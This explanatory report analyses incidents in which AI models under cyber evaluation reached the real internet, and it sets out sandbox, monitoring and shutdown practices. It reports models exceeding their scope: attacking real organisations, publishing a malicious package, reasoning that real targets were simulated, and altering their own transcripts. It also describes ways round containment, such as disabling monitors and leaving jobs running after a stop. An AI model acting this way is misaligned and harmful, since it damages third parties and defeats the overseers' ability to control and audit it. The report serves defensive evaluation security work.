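A single test connection from inside each environment would have revealed the mistake. Anthropic agrees that validating every internet path beforehand would have helped. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely been relying on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The prompts did not add a second layer, because they only repeated what Anthropic believed about the configuration.

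The review afterwards had a similar weakness. On July 23, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. It identified three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it could reach by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

The first search relied on AI agents and missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, such as public internet addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Its design was better because it started from traces of actual connections, whereas the first search depended partly on a judgement about which runs could have had one. If the harness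 had tested the connection at the start of every run and logged the result, Anthropic could have listed the affected runs without searching transcripts.

### Was the harness or the model to blame?

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed operations and thought the models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable. At the end of August, it described a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend), namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It still thought the setup had contributed. By September, it put much more of the blame on the model, and it regretted having used what Claude said to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

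Several experiments supported the change. Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs from the incident, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during the run. Anthropic also replayed the run in which the internal research model had stopped its attack, which in July had been grounds for cautious optimism. In most of the replays, the model continued the attack.

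Other results suggest that the harness contributed to the model's behaviour. When Anthropic added clues to Opus 4.7's transcript that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Stating the permitted targets in the prompt might have had a similar effect, but none of the four prompts did this.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened with the network closed, and they also would not have happened if the model had stopped when it saw signs of a real target. An evaluator can do much more about the network, because closing and testing it takes little time, while improving a model's judgement is slow and leaves some risk. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.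 The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do so on the real internet.

### Anthropic's rules for partners

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows internally:

- Cyber evaluations run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model's API, and the keys stay outside the sandbox.
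- The partner verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- The model under test first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Its instructions are to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The partner confirms that each challenge is solvable in principle.
- The prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, phrased as instructions.
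- A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

The rule about phrasing responds directly to the incidents. If someone misconfigures the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model that finds a connection may conclude that the internet is fake. "You should not access the internet" is still a valid instruction in that case.

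Clear instructions can make agents much less likely to compromise out-of-scope systems. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production harness and system prompt cut this tendency to less than 1% of the baseline. But the Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts, and a 99% reduction still leaves some attacks across many thousands of runs.

Verifying the configuration every time is worthwhile because mistakes are common. When Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to harm outside the sandbox.

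Supervised escape attempts are the most demanding item on the list, but they do reveal problems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) reports that the company's red-teaming agents found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because an evaluation may include thousands of runs and the agent in only one of them has to escape. Anthropic therefore recommends probing at length, ideally inside a second sandbox.

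US government guidance is similar. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents. NIST contributed through CAISI, whose name now apparently has "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

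NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) tells organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. It recommends single-use infrastructure, access limited to what the task needs, and a strict list of permitted network destinations behind a monitored gateway. It approves of using AI systems to attack the controls, but only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

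The agencies also ask organisations to define and score near misses, in which no incident happened but one was reasonably foreseeable. An open connection that no agent used would probably qualify. If Irregular or Anthropic had been looking for near misses, they could have found the misconfiguration as soon as an agent loaded a harmless web page.

Some evaluators cannot seal the network. UK AISI had given its agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute made before resuming most of its work: it tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments.

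### Monitoring a run and stopping it

A monitor can watch network traffic, the agent's actions or the model's written reasoning. UK AISI discovered its July incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, but the agents had already acted against real people. Anthropic's new classifier instead blocks an action before the tool call runs if the model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. It also ends the task and alerts a person.

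The layout of the harness limits what such a classifier can prevent. If the agent loop runs outside the sandbox, the harness can refuse any command the model requests. But a script the agent started earlier can keep acting without any new tool call, so the evaluator also needs network controls.

Deciding what should trigger an alarm is difficult. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and Sahin, 2026) draws on the study of malware, which may behave differently when it detects an analyst's test machine. The paper recommends treating an agent's probing of its environment as a sign of risk, testing agents in several versions of the harness, and reporting the worst result. Scanning the network is odd behaviour in the web shop task, but it is often part of the job in a hacking test, where an alarm for it would go off constantly.

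Lu advises keeping the monitor's findings from the agent, which could otherwise learn what evaluators look for. A monitor that blocks actions can't hide its findings completely, because the agent sees that something failed. Ending the run at once, as Anthropic's classifier does, at least stops the agent from trying a different approach.

#### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed how staff respond when they are unsure whether an alert is real. Its monitors examine models' reasoning and tool use, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically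 if nobody responds.

The rule's main strength is that it makes pausing the default. The two limits together allow about an hour. On July 19, a pause one hour after the alert would have come at 13:03 UTC, 100 minutes before the first recorded reading of stored secrets. This assumes the rule would have covered that alert, which came from a cybersecurity tool.

The rule might not have helped with the June 27 alert, after which responders let the run continue. Someone could call that alert a false positive because the behaviour looked normal for the test, or a true positive because the agents were using the mirror to move through the network. The rule needs to cover alerts that are accurate but seem expected.

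An hour is also long enough for serious harm. Mythos 5's malicious package was publicly available for roughly that long.

#### Work that outlives the agent

Stopping an agent may not stop what it has started. The agent may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a job or left a program running. Lu gives the example of a program that acts when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so halting the agent sets it off. The harness therefore has to record what each agent starts and which permissions that work uses. Before halting an agent, the harness disables anything that the loss of the agent's signal would trigger. As part of the stop, it also cancels the agent's jobs and schedules and revokes the access they use.

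Lu would allow a run to continue after an agent has left the inner sandbox if it stays observable and within agreed limits. The run must stop if it threatens the outer boundary, reaches a test limit or loses adequate monitoring. Without the last condition, an agent could gain time by disabling the monitor. The monitor's credentials also have to stay outside the systems it watches, unlike the credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which agents read on July 19.

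The agent should also have a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after it couldn't abort its task. A tool that ends the run and records the reason would be easy to add and would help the evaluator find broken tasks.

### Records the agent can't change

Agents can sometimes alter parts of their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. An evaluator should keep at least one record created outside the agent's sandbox, such as a proxy's log of model calls or a network gateway's traffic log. If the transcript shows only a test of the refund code but the gateway log shows a large upload, the discrepancy is a reason to investigate.

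Lu would also store each test's configuration, the evidence about its controls and the verifier's findings where neither the agents nor the controls can edit them. These records have to last. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened, and could not have done so if it had deleted the transcripts after publishing the scores.

### Can monitoring replace isolation?

The argument for relying on monitors has merit. Isolation makes tests less realistic, and at OpenAI it failed against flaws nobody knew about. Monitors have also done well in retrospective tests. Anthropic says its live monitors reliably catch the behaviours in its incidents. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. On this view, an evaluator could leave the network open and stop any run that went wrong.

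But both companies tested these monitors on incidents they already understood, which is easier than catching something new. Even then, Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. A closed network would have blocked the package whatever the model had written.

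Monitoring may also get harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in its pre-deployment tests. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

False alarms are also a problem when an evaluation has many runs. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand would raise about 141 false alarms across Anthropic's 141,006 runs. Even if it also caught all six runs in which Anthropic's first review found real intrusions, only about 4% of its alarms would be genuine. People who see mostly false alarms start dismissing alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated flags on flawed training environments as false positives.

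A monitor that only raises an alarm also acts too late to stop irreversible actions, such as publishing a package or stealing a password. A monitor that blocks actions in advance avoids this, but it is then another barrier and has to be right every time.

Monitoring can't replace isolation where isolation is possible, as it is for most tests. The web shop task needs no internet access, and neither do most capture-the-flag exercises. Isolated runs still need monitoring, because a sealed sandbox may have a flaw that only an agent's behaviour reveals.

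Tests that need the live internet are the hard cases, because monitoring has to provide much of the protection that isolation otherwise would. For its unreleased models, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. An evaluator who can't should use simulated websites, even though the result will be less realistic.
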